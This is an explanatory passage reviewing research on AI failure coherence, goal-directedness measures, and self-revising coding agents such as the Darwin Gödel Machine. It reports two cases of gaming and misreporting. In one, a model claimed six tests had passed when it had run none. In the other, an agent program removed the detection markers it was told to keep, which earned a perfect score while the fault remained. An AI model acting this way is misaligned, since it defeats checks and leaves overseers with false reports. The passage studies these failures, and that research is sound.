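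Averaging several answers had a clearer effect. With o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. If a model's error consists of a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.4, averaging 32 answers cuts the variance to 0.0125 and error-incoherence from 80 to 11 per cent. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is often impractical for a model that acts in the world, because it usually can't undo its first attempt and try again.

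Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on all groups of questions. Their error-incoherence was lower on easy questions and tended to be higher on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy, and the Llama 3 family didn't show it on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. On the hardest questions, variance fell more slowly than bias as the models grew. For instance, if squared bias falls from 0.3 to 0.1 and variance from 0.2 to 0.15, error-incoherence rises from 40 to 60 per cent even though the answers vary less.

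### Where the variance comes from

These figures alone don't show how much of the variance comes from random sampling. For the multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues preceded each question with ten sets of worked examples in turn and took three answers per set. The variance therefore combines the model's random choice of words with its response to the examples. When they counted these effects separately on GPQA, models often changed their answers for either reason. An observer who can see the examples may allow for their effect, but can't predict the random choices without knowing the random numbers used to make them.

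In one experiment, they trained small models to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface by taking steps downhill. The models always chose the most probable next symbol, with no random sampling, so anyone with a copy could have predicted every step. They calculated variance from where the models ended up after starting from 4,096 different points. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. Variance in this experiment measures how unevenly a fixed procedure works from different starting points, not how unpredictable it is.

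Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail in inconsistent ways that don't correspond to any stable goal. RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, disputes this in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be extremely incoherent by Hägele and colleagues' definition, because its variance far exceeds its bias, but RobertM sees no reason to infer that it won't coherently pursue goals contrary to our interests. A rock is extremely coherent by the same definition. RobertM adds that their paper largely assumes away models that scheme deceptively.

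Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that we would be in a much better position with a model whose errors were that small. He also expects simple measurements of how errors change with scale to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. He may be right, but the choice of measurement matters, because Model C has a high share of variance and its behaviour is still reliable and easy to forecast.

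*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that grouping questions by length of reasoning is not enough to establish the conclusion. The hot mess paper's comparison of attempts at the same question partly answers this, but it doesn't show whether long reasoning causes inconsistent errors or results from them. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but objects that a single measure lumps together failures with different causes and remedies. According to *From drift to hot mess failures variance in long horizon*, the author has since suggested a narrower label for what the paper measures, such as "cross-sample error-consistency". That label fits the experiments better, since they compare a model's repeated errors with one another and don't test for a goal behind them. The commercial models used in the experiments date from 2025,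 and newer ones may behave differently.

The paper also reports an informal survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six other people ranked them by coherence. Those ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent. With so few judges, this is at most evidence about what people believe.

### Models' preferences and goals

*Utility Engineering* (2025) computes utilities from the preferences that language models express, and reports that the models have coherent systems of values that go beyond repeating biases in their training. This finding at first seems to contradict Hägele and colleagues.

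Both findings could be true, because a model's answers can fit a ranking on average and still vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a model chooses x over y in 70 per cent of attempts, y over z in 70 per cent and x over z in 85 per cent. The ranking x, y, z fits all three majorities, but an observer who uses it to predict each choice between x and y will be wrong 30 per cent of the time. A model may also prefer one described outcome to another without acting to bring it about.

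*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully models use the abilities they have, so a model doesn't count as less goal-directed just because it lacks a skill. For example, a model might find a price correctly 95 per cent of the time and add up a bill correctly 95 per cent of the time. If it uses both abilities fully and its errors are independent, it should succeed on about 90 per cent of tasks that require both. A score of 70 per cent would suggest that it isn't fully using them. On four tasks that combined abilities in this way, most of the models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were not fully goal-directed.

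An observer who knew such a model's goal and all its abilities would expect too much of it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a second difficulty. The agent it tested coped with changes that left a task equally difficult, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals affected its behaviour. To predict such an agent, an observer has to know its surroundings as well as its task. The study also notes that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

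### Programs that revise their own code

The Gödel machine has to prove that a rewrite will help before making it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that tests its rewrites instead. It starts with one coding program, which uses a language model to write and edit software, and repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a program from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few working descendants.
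2. A language model reads the record of a task that the program attempted and suggests an improvement.
3. The program edits its own code to make the improvement.
4. The system tests the new version and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The underlying language model and the rules for running the archive never change. A program can change only the code around the model, such as its tools and the order in which it works. One useful change replaced a tool that overwrote whole files with one that could edit a single passage.

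Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. They compared it with versions that lacked one of its features. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the best resulting program solved:

| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Programs edit themselves, with an archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |
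| The starting program makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edit the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always edit the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row compares a revised procedure with a fixed one. Letting the editing program improve raised the final score by 11 percentage points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot. The Polyglot scores come from only 50 tasks, so the 10-point difference is five tasks. The search also used those tasks to choose between programs, which tends to inflate the winner's score. On the full Polyglot set, the best program solved 30.7 per cent of tasks, compared with 14.2 per cent for the starting program.

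Some of the gains remained when Zhang and colleagues switched the language model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the best SWE-bench program solved 59.5 per cent of tasks, while the starting program solved 19 per cent. The difference was much smaller on Polyglot, where the best program solved 36.8 per cent and the starting program solved 35.6 per cent.

Three runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The result of a run therefore looks fairly predictable, although three runs are few and the paper gives no standard deviation for the version with a fixed editor. The edits themselves seem less predictable. Only 51.3 per cent of the programs that the full system produced on SWE-bench could still edit code, and different attempts to build the same tool could perform very differently.

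Runs may differ because the system picks programs from the archive at random, or because the language model's output varies when it writes an edit or attempts a test. The spread between runs doesn't distinguish these causes. Researchers could separate them by testing one finished program repeatedly and by repeating the whole search with the same random numbers for choosing programs.

### Raising the score without doing the task

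Zhang and colleagues also used the system to correct a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After a long exchange, the model sometimes wrote a command and its result as plain text without running anything. In one case it wrote that six tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect when the model was only imitating earlier tool use, the researchers had the program add markers to its log whenever it used a tool. A model that was imitating tool use would copy the markers into its text, where a hidden checker would find them. The best possible score was 2. After 150 rounds, one program had reached 1.67 through real fixes, such as removing imaginary commands from the model's output. Another scored 2 after only two edits, but it had stopped logging the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the fault remained and the checker could no longer detect it.

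An observer would have been right to expect the system to raise its score, but wrong to expect the top-scoring program to stop the model inventing results. This cheating happened more often when the program had access to the checker's code. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and edits from the main experiments and found no sign that programs had memorised test answers.

### Later versions

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) collects scores for several self-revising programs. SICA went from 17 to 53 per cent on a random selection of SWE-bench tasks. Two later systems reached 56.7 and 78.3 per cent on a set of 60 tasks, and the second also reached 93.3 per cent on Polyglot. The systems used different language models and different sets of tasks, so the scores don't show which way of revising code works best.

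Some successors change how the search chooses what to edit. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), in its review of other systems, explains that a program's own score can be a poor guide to how well it will improve itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore judges a program by the scores of all its descendants, a measure that *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as an approximation to the Gödel machine. If one program solves 40 per cent of tasks and its descendants average 42, while another solves 35 per cent and its descendants average 50, the second is the better one to develop. For the same reason, an observer can't rely on the present version's score to forecast how good later versions will be.

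Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, let a program learn from its attempts at several tasks at once, or from how a program in another line of descent handled the same task. They prove that this leads to faster and better convergence if the effects of different edits simply add up. This assumption excludes edits that work well alone but interfere with each other, and real software often contains such edits.

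Other successors open more of the procedure to revision. In *Hyperagents* (2026), a program can also rewrite the part of itself that decides how to produce later versions, so it can get better at improving itself as well as at the tasks. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) criticises earlier systems for keeping their tests fixed, because programs may eventually pass them all or find ways to cheat. It lets the evaluators change along with the programs, but promotes a new evaluator only after an independent check against known correct results. An observer would therefore have to forecast the test, which was known in the earlier systems, and could rely only on the independent check to do so.
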